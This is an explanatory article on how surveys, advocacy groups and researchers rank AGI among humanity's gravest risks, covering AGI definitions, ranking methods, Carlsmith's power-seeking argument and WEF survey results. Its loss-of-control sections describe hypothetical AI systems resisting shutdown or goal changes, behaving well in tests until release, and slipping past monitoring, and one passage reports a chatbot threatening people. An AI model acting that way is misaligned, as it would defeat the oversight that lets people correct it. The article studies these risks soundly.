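# How experts and the press rank artificial general intelligence among the world's gravest risks

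## What AGI means and what a risk ranking measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Since 2023, surveys, expert panels, analysts and news outlets have placed it among the gravest dangers to humanity, beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though their lists more often name "AI" or a particular use of AI than AGI. In October 2026, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. published McIntyre's (2026) *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100*. But according to an editorial in the medical journal The Lancet, cited in CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission behind the list did not aim to rank threats. A place on such a list means little unless readers know what the item was and how the order was decided.

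### Definitions of AGI

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, reports that by about 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the talking guides in shopping centres. A group of researchers planning a book about the field's original ambition, a machine with the full range of human intelligence, wanted a name that excluded such programs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. AGI is therefore a demanding subset of the very wide class called AI, though definitions differ on how demanding.

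OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* includes this wording. Under this definition, a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing each step.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological test instead. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental skills and its depth in each. The test covers ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the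 total score, and 100% signifies AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

A system can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. A system that outperforms people at most paid work but keeps nothing from one task to the next would be AGI under OpenAI's definition, but not under the ten-domain test, where it could never score above 90%. A system that scores 100% on the test has the general abilities of an educated adult, but it may lack the specialist know-how of a tax lawyer or a chip designer, and the test doesn't cover motor skills. It could therefore still fall short of OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this,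 saying that they are measuring human-level AI and leave the economic question to others.

The argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, ran along these lines, though few participants said which definition they meant. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model qualified as AGI, Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived; according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he offered no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objected that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. GPT-5's score of 57% is a year old and Astra would presumably do better, but memory looks like an obstacle. Huxiu describes Astra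 inventing its own notation in unfamiliar environments and then discarding it, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, instead defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns something new. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, drops a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase a system's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. Business Standard notes that the test's organisers do not regard the result as proof of AGI. People with incompatible definitions would go on disagreeing after a system had met one of them, so Huxiu is wrong to infer that the dispute would have ended if a system had crossed the threshold.

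Even a single definition leaves choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, separates the psychological theory, which originated outside AI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as a pass. The weighting can change a model's total considerably, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares totals under a range of averaging rules. GPT-5's ten domain scores have an ordinary average of 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

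Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and usually means a system far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly set their bar for AGI at one educated person, well below the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. The boundary is blurry in practice, since a system can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at others that any adult can manage.

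These distinctions help someone reading a list of risks work out what respondents had in mind. Fraud with cloned voices requires only AI, replacing most workers would require something like AGI, and many extinction scenarios assume systems well past AGI. A single item can also cover several of these. The Lancet commission's item was "malicious use" of AI, and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage that includes in that item loss of control to an unaligned AGI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend).

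### The parts of a ranking

Every risk ranking depends on which items its compilers list, since a danger they leave out cannot be ranked. A broad item such as "AI" may rank higher than any of five narrower items covering the same worries, because it combines the concerns of people who fear very different things.

A risk ranking also depends on who answers. Specialists know the most about the danger they study, but many of them chose the subject because they already thought it serious. Executives tend to see risks as threats to a business. Members of the public may be relying on recent news.

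The period a ranking covers matters more for AGI than for most dangers, because AGI may not exist yet. Someone who expects it around 2035 can, without contradiction, rank it near the bottom for the next two years and at the top for the next twenty, while their ranking of floods would hardly change.

A risk ranking may be based on respondents' judgments of likelihood, severity (the harm if the event happens), or expected loss (the probability of the event multiplied by that harm). Many surveys use none of these and only count how many people name the risk.

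Finally, a ranking depends on the rule used to combine many answers into one order. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some disaster, and three say 0.1%, one says 1% and one says 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%, while the mean is just over 10%. If another danger is rated at 5%, the disaster ranks below it by the median but above it by the mean. A reader who sees only the finished list can't tell which rule was used.

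Three invented risks show how much depends on the measure alone. The figures cover the next twenty years.

| Invented risk | Chance that it happens | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Epidemic | 20% | 5 million | 1 million |
| Comet | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |

The flood ranks first by likelihood, followed by the epidemic and then the comet. Ranking by worst case reverses that order. Ranking by expected loss puts the epidemic first, the comet second and the flood a close third. Each danger leads one ranking, so a headline writer could truthfully describe any of them as the leading risk.

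Suppose a pollster asks 100 people which of the three worries them most, and 45 say the flood, 35 the comet and 20 the epidemic. This produces a fourth order, with the epidemic last despite its having the highest expected death toll. If the pollster had split the flood into "coastal flood" and "river flood", and 25 people had chosen the first and 20 the second, the comet would have come first with the same 35 votes, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

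### Risks and priorities

Some well-known lists that put AI at the top rank priorities rather than risks. They order problems by how much good an extra person or dollar would do. That depends on the size of the danger, but also on neglect (how little others are already doing) and tractability (how much extra effort would help).

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems, compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the organisation quantified tractability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve. The post suggests that this might be anywhere from 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and about 1% where it is slow.

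The invented risks can also be ranked by priority under that definition. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on floods, $50 billion on epidemics and $100 million on comets over the period, and that doubling any of these budgets would prevent a tenth of the expected deaths from that risk. Doubling the flood budget would save 9,000 people for an extra $1 billion. Doubling the epidemic budget would save 100,000, or 2,000 per billion, and doubling the comet budget would save 10,000, or 100,000 per billion. Comets are therefore the top priority and epidemics the lowest, even though epidemics have by far the largest expected loss. The ranking also depends on tractability. If doubling the comet budget prevented only a thousandth of the expected deaths, it would save 1,000 people per billion, and comets would fall to last place.

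In July 2026 the website of 80,000 Hours showed its "core problems" in this order:

1. Power-seeking AI systems
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

This order comes from the site's menu, which is not labelled a ranking. But it matches the organisation's main list from March, except that the March list also had wild animal suffering between factory farming and global health. AGI is not an item. The first entry concerns AI systems that accumulate power while their goals conflict with human values, and the second concerns people who use AI to seize or keep power.

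AI occupies the first two places partly because of how 80,000 Hours divides the subject. The organisation had ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first since 2016, as a single problem. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a separate entry for AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The same revision merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, so nuclear war has no separate entry, but this does not mean the organisation considers it minor.

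This ranking depends heavily on how neglected each problem is. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks of AI, and that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, about a 500th of the money for climate change. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the gap between pandemic and climate funding at only "over 10 times", presumably because the two figures count different kinds of spending. The same guide also argues that climate change, though hugely destructive, is unlikely to end civilisation. Climate change's low place thus reflects judgements about both the danger and the existing effort, and readers cannot tell from the position alone how much each contributed. When the organisation moved climate change out of its top category, as announced in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings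 of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the move was not evidence that the climate had become any safer.

A ranking also depends on values. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, counts the interests of animals, and will back work that may well achieve nothing if the possible gain is large enough. It also believes that AGI could arrive soon and transform the world. If it did not hold all of these views, it says, AI would stand out less and factory farming and global health would move up; if it also did not count animals, global health might come first. Someone who cares only about people alive today but expects transformative AGI by 2030 would plausibly still put AI and biological risks at the top. So the forecast about AGI can justify AI's high rank with much less reliance on moral philosophy than critics sometimes assume.

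80,000 Hours does not use a formula to produce the final order. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the organisation's account of its procedure: staff survey domain experts and general advisers "who share our values", and one person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation before it settles its position. The list is therefore the considered opinion of a like-minded group. It is useful to a reader who shares the group's outlook, but it is weak independent evidence that AI is the greatest danger. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in places. It also points out that if everyone followed its advice, the list would have to change completely, because the neglected problems would no longer be neglected.

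## Why AGI is placed among the gravest risks, and the objections

People who rank AI among the gravest risks mostly rely on five arguments: humans could lose control of highly capable systems, malicious people could use AI to mount worse attacks, competition could push developers to cut safety testing short, a small group could use AI to seize power, and AI could speed up its own development and leave little time to respond. Some of these arguments require a more capable system than others. Competition and faster development do damage only by making the other dangers more likely or harder to correct.

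### Loss of control

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be dangerous. In his view, almost any sufficiently advanced system that pursues goals will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being changed. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

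The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have humane values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims help with so many different final goals.

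Suppose a system's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computers would let it calculate faster, so it has a reason to acquire them, including computers that people are using for something else. None of this requires fear of death or ill will towards anyone. Bostrom points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different ambitions all do it, because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of whatever they want.

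Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, objects that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. He may well be right, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire. Bostrom allows that designers might build a system that places no value on its own survival, but it would still have a reason to keep running while it had work left to do.

Bostrom's own qualifications do more to limit the argument. A system has this reason to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future. Acquiring extra resources may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology to use them or faces rivals of similar power. An agent may also change its goals on purpose, for example to convince others that it will keep a promise. But even a system with a modest goal, such as making just 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring equipment to check and recheck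 its count if doing so had no downside for it.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it sounds, because it is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This is still only a claim about possibility, so estimating the risk requires further premises about how people will make and use AI.

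In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined this as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which includes extinction but also a world in which people survive without any say in what happens. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Such a system might be very bad at many ordinary jobs and so fall short of AGI, but it would have to surpass the best specialists at some of these powerful tasks, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

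| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
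| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

If premise 3 or premise 5 were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise to almost 13%. Making any other premise certain would leave it below 8%. The instrumental convergence thesis supports premises 3 and 4 because it explains why a system with a flawed goal might seek power. It doesn't explain why developers would fail to notice the flaw, or why everyone else would fail to contain the system.

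On premise 3, Carlsmith worries mainly about how developers train AI. They search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that produce it. A system could therefore behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently and lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could deliberately behave well until its release. Carlsmith still gave the premise a probability of 40%, partly because training a system hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

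Premise 5 depends on how people react to early failures. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. But he worried that people might learn only to suppress the failures they could see, while more capable systems learned which attempts would get caught. AI companies and governments did respond to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, though it is too early to say whether their response will be enough.

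The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a simpler argument that he calls the "gorilla problem": humans now decide the fate of less intelligent apes, so they should hesitate to create something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith found this kind of reasoning suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

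### Objections to the loss-of-control argument

Critics complain that such an argument merely multiplies unsupported guesses. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He says that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly" and that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also says that low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%. Modest errors compound quickly. If all six probabilities were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 1.6%; if they were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be almost 13%.

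However, unreliable inputs could also make the answer too low. People are often reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. They may also underestimate how likely the later premises would be if the earlier ones were true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if systems without all three properties sought power anyway. Carlsmith recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already had the first answer in mind. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who shared his concern, and rearranging the premises cannot correct for that. His figure is a reasonable basis for taking the danger seriously, but it is far too unstable to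 determine AI's exact rank in a list of risks.

Another objection concerns premise 1. LeCun doubts that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will ever lead to human-level intelligence, and Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with other methods. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that progress might stall because language models learn from text that people wrote. This quickly raises their abilities towards the human level, but they may then level off unless someone finds a new approach.

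Premise 1 does not specify a method, though, so a sceptic who rejects it has to think that every approach will fail until 2070, including those nobody has invented yet. Even if the premise's probability fell from 65% to 20% and the other figures stayed the same, the total would still be 1.6%, which is high for a catastrophe of this size. The objection is stronger against the claim that AGI will arrive within a few years, and so against AI's place on a list that covers only the next few years.

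Ord also thinks that language models weaken the traditional picture of a power-seeking machine. When he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the leading systems were game-playing programs trained to defeat an opponent, and they had no information about human values. A language model has learned from an enormous number of stories and moral judgements, and it is not inherently an agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions. In Ord's view, such systems already have plenty of information about human values, and the difficulty now is making them care about those values. But he also expected that people could turn language models into powerful agents, and developers have since worked hard to do so.

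The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will transform society as electricity did but remain a tool. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They think people can keep control of AI by restricting and monitoring it, even if its developers have not managed to give it the right goals.

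*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that such control is enough. Carlsmith had already raised a doubt by contrasting power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread and isn't cleverer than the people trying to contain it. Safeguards against such AI would have to work against an opponent looking for gaps, even at the least careful company. Restriction and monitoring look much more dependable for systems whose work people can check than for systems that surpass the people checking them, and Carlsmith's argument concerns the latter.

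### Misuse

The argument from misuse applies even without AGI. Its premises are that very few people want to cause mass death and that most of those who do lack the skill. If AI supplies that skill, more of them could act. Ord applies this reasoning to engineered pandemics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million would release a catastrophic pathogen and that 30,000 people know how to make one. If skill and motive are unrelated, the chance that anyone has both is about 3%. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, about three would have both.

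Ord thinks language models are speeding up an existing danger, since biological techniques were already spreading quickly to people with less training and more basic laboratories. The models' instructions help an attacker who lacks knowledge more than one who lacks materials, equipment or laboratory practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic risks of this sort is to make society more resilient to attacks, whoever carries them out and with whatever tools. This answer is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. AI that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers, and a company can often release a fix within days. Vaccines take much longer to develop. According to Ord, none had taken less than ten years before Covid, and even the Covid vaccines took about a year.

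Resilience could still help a great deal in biology, particularly through measures that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ord recommends genetic sequencing of waste water, which could reveal an unknown virus spreading before people fall ill, and cleaner indoor air through filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Resilience is a good reason to think that misuse is a manageable risk, but governments have been slow to pay for it. Ord says spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain even after Covid, and worse in the United States.

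### Competition

Safety measures can take money and time or reduce a system's performance, a burden researchers call an "alignment tax". A developer that accepts this burden may fall behind one that does not. Carlsmith concludes that without strong coordination between developers, the incautious ones will put pressure on everyone else to take similar risks. The same reasoning applies to states that fear losing a military or economic lead. It also applies to any valuable AI system, not only AGI, although the pressure presumably grows with the system's value.

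Ord's example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft released a powerful chatbot while trying to win search customers from Google. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist for writing a negative story about it, and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thinks it was simulating a character who makes such threats, not seeking vengeance. But Microsoft had released a badly flawed product to the public, and Google responded by merging its two main AI laboratories and concentrating on getting ever larger models into its products. Ord feared that companies in such a race would resist regulation and find it harder to stop if a system began to look dangerous.

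Competition does not always prevent restraint. Carlsmith notes that countries have built fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, that accidents led the United States and others to cut back on nuclear power, and that scientists have refrained from cloning people. Companies also have selfish reasons to avoid a disaster, including lawsuits and angry customers. Carlsmith also makes a less encouraging comparison with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. Many separate actors each gain from emitting carbon and bear only a small part of the damage. AI developers are in a similar position with the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

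### Concentration of power

AI that does what it is told creates a different danger. Rulers and company bosses depend on large numbers of people, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that controlled it could manage without them and might hold on to power indefinitely. This would take something close to AGI, because the systems would have to replace most of the people a government relies on, though much less capable systems are enough for mass surveillance and automated propaganda.

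Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI, because his calculation covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions and so leaves this danger out. Measures against loss of control may not reduce this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would be safe in Carlsmith's sense but still very useful to a dictator.

One objection is that several companies and governments are building similar systems and would hold one another in check. This is plausible if their systems remain roughly equal, but the check would fail if one developer pulled far ahead, which is more likely if progress suddenly accelerates. Ord also points out that the cost of computing power has already made it impossible to run a leading AI laboratory as a nonprofit or as a rich company's side project, and has given a few corporations great influence over the laboratories.

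### Automated AI research

AI could do AI research. If it did this well, each generation of systems could help build a better one more quickly, while legislatures, courts and safety researchers kept working at roughly their present speed. If progress that used to take four years came to take one, a regulator that needed two years to write a rule would have eight years' worth of progress to catch up with. Carlsmith adds that faster progress would cause more general upheaval and give a developer a few months ahead of its rivals a larger advantage in capability.

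This argument requires a system that is excellent at one profession, even if it is poor at many others. Advocates often expect AGI to follow soon afterwards. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) and others, AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. Prospect (2025) describes one of its endings, in which an AI in the mid-2030s releases a biological weapon that kills most of humanity.

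In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says he thinks AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosive rise in intelligence. The interview also lists as a common mistake treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. If Ord is right about self-improvement, Carlsmith's argument survives because it does not rely on very rapid progress, but scenarios like *AI 2027* would be much less convincing.

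Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim distinguishes what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. In a slide presentation that shares the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows an innovation from new methods to products, then to early users, and finally to the slow adaptation of whole organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit, so he expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. Safety is one reason for delay. The evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, including who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Mistakes in such decisions are serious, and in the essay Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to make organisations slow to trust new AI.

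The AI Futures Project rejects the forecast of slow adoption. Even if hospitals and courts do adopt AI slowly, that offers limited protection, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research as soon as it has built it, and a terrorist can use AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Slow adoption would mainly limit dangers that depend on AI running much of the economy or government, including those in some versions of Carlsmith's premise 5 and most of those in the argument about concentrated power.

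Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to the alternatives. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still accept Carlsmith's 5%. They object more directly to drastic measures meant to prevent superintelligent AI from escaping control, which they argue would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. This is a strong argument about what governments should do, but a weaker one about how high the danger should rank.

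### Why advocates rank AGI above better-documented dangers

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed many millions of people, while AGI has killed nobody. The first argument for ranking AGI high anyway is that its harm might be permanent. Humanity recovered from the world wars and from Covid, but people who lost control to more capable systems might never get it back, and the systems would have reasons to stop them from regaining it.

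AGI's lack of precedent is another reason it is placed among the gravest risks. Human beings have survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each of those centuries, the odds of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. Ord uses this kind of reasoning to put very low limits on the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. AGI has no such record. Without one, people have less reason for confidence, though this doesn't show that the risk is high, and they might have to get their response right the first time.

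Finally, AI could make other dangers worse. It could help someone engineer a pandemic, or upset the balance between nuclear powers in ways such as making one side's weapons easier to find. A list that counts the resulting deaths under "pandemic" or "nuclear war" will understate AI's contribution, but counting them under "AI" will make those other risks look smaller.

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guesses at the probability that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In a 2024 talk, he described how he thought the risks had changed.

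| Danger | Estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) | Change by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed, no clear direction |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, no clear direction |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

He put the total risk from all dangers at one in six, with AI accounting for well over half of it. The Generalist's podcast page *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* still attributes the one-in-six figure to him.

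Ord's estimate for nuclear war is so low because he counts only disasters from which humanity would never recover. He knew of no established scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to extinction, and no convincing account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. A war that killed a billion people would therefore add little to his estimate if the survivors rebuilt. His estimate for climate change is low for a similar reason, since most of the existential risk comes from extreme warming rather than the warming scientists think likely. For pandemics, he was particularly concerned about research that makes pathogens deadlier or more contagious, because pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. His estimate for AI rests mainly on the possibility that a system seizes control of the future, which he considered the most plausible way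 for AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

Ord did not give new estimates in 2024 because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought no risk had changed enough to alter them. He thought climate risk had fallen somewhat, because the world had moved away from the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for work on arms control and the likelihood of a new arms race. On AI, he thought the move to language models had raised the risk in some ways and lowered it in others, commercial racing had raised it, and government attention had lowered it. That last judgement is now dated, because it relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President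 Trump revoked in January 2025.

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The figure for AI could therefore be as low as 1 in 30 and the one for pandemics as high as 1 in 10, so his estimates don't establish which risk is greater. The figure for nuclear war could rise to 3 in 1,000, which is still only about a tenth of the lowest figure for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called a margin of only three surprisingly confident for this subject. It also noted that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The 1 in 10 might refer only to systems that seize control, or it might include a slow handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse by people. A reader who cites the figure for one of these different dangers may be using a probability that Ord meant for all of them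 together.

### The claim that present harms should rank higher

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can cause harm even if it is a normal technology. They list entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and argue that if AI is normal, these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell stressed that its argument against drastic intervention does not apply to laws about harms that AI is already causing or will soon cause, such as deepfakes, misinformation and environmental damage.

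Present harms rank first by likelihood because they are already happening. Whether they also rank first by expected loss depends on how improbable the catastrophe is. A speculative danger can still have a probability of several per cent, so calling the catastrophe speculative doesn't settle the ranking. The AI Futures Project objects to the essay for setting such dangers aside as a category. Anyone who wants to rank present harms higher by expected loss has to argue that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, and the best way to do so is to dispute Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5. Advocates of the catastrophic view likewise have to defend those premises, since the size of the disaster is not evidence for them.

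Both sides also worry about concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as an ordinary technology, include concentration of power among its systemic risks. 80,000 Hours, which expects AI to be far from ordinary, lists extreme power concentration second among its core problems.

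## Surveys of leaders and risk managers

Most of the arguments for ranking AGI high come from philosophers and AI researchers. Two large annual surveys collect the opinions of people who run companies and public bodies, many of whom have no special knowledge of AI. The Global Risks Perception Survey, which supplies the rankings in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), covers dangers to the whole world. The Allianz Risk Barometer, run by the German insurer Allianz, covers dangers to businesses. In the 2026 results, both released in January, AI ranked second on Allianz's list and fifth, eighth or 30th on the Forum's lists, depending on the question.

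### From answers to a ranking

The World Economic Forum draws its respondents from its own network of contacts in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society, so they are not a random sample. The survey for the 2026 report ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and received 1,564 responses, of which the organisers kept 1,302. They excluded responses that were completed in less than two minutes, included only answers about the respondent's background, or looked like duplicates.

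Of those 1,302 people, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, 10% in government and 10% in international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America, and 6% in Eastern Asia. The global ranking gives every respondent equal weight, regardless of their expertise in AI.

The organisers gave respondents a list of 33 global risks, meaning events or conditions that would harm a significant part of the world's economy, population or natural resources. They ranked these risks in two ways. First, respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and the organisers ranked the risks by how many people chose each. Second, respondents scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the organisers ranked the risks by average score.

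Only 1,105 people scored any risks. Everyone who completed this part gave 66 scores, so most of them can't have thought about each one for long.

Respondents to the severity question don't give a probability, and "likely impact" is ambiguous. Some may score how bad the harm would be if it happened, while others may lower their score for a danger they consider improbable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of ending civilisation could reasonably give it 7 on the first reading and 1 on the second. The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who expects AI to kill everyone can't score it higher than another respondent might score a deep recession.

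Averaging lowers the rank of dangers that divide opinion. Suppose a tenth of respondents score AI at 7 because they fear extinction, and everyone else scores it at 3. AI then averages 3.4. If everyone scores pollution at 4, pollution ranks higher, even though nobody thinks pollution could end humanity. A danger therefore ranks high on this list only if many people consider it at least fairly serious.

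### The AI item

The item on the list is "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The World Economic Forum defines it as "Intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". The definition explicitly includes generative AI, which produces text and images.

This definition covers AGI, since building it would be an advance in AI, but it also covers a recruitment program that unfairly rejects applicants. It doesn't mention AGI and sets no minimum level of capability or harm. A respondent who believes AGI is impossible could still give the item 7 because of job losses, and the published averages do not separate that respondent from one who fears losing control of a superintelligent system. The survey therefore doesn't rank AGI fifth, or at any other position.

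### The 2026 results

The table compares AI with some of the dangers that often appear beside it.

| Listed risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
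| State-based armed conflict | 2nd | 5th | 12th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 26th | 27th | 22nd |

AI ranks just below infectious diseases and the item that includes nuclear weapons over two years, but above both over ten years. Extreme weather ranks above AI in all three columns. Nuclear war is harder to compare with AI because a respondent could count it under either armed conflict or weapons, but AI ranks above both of those items over ten years.

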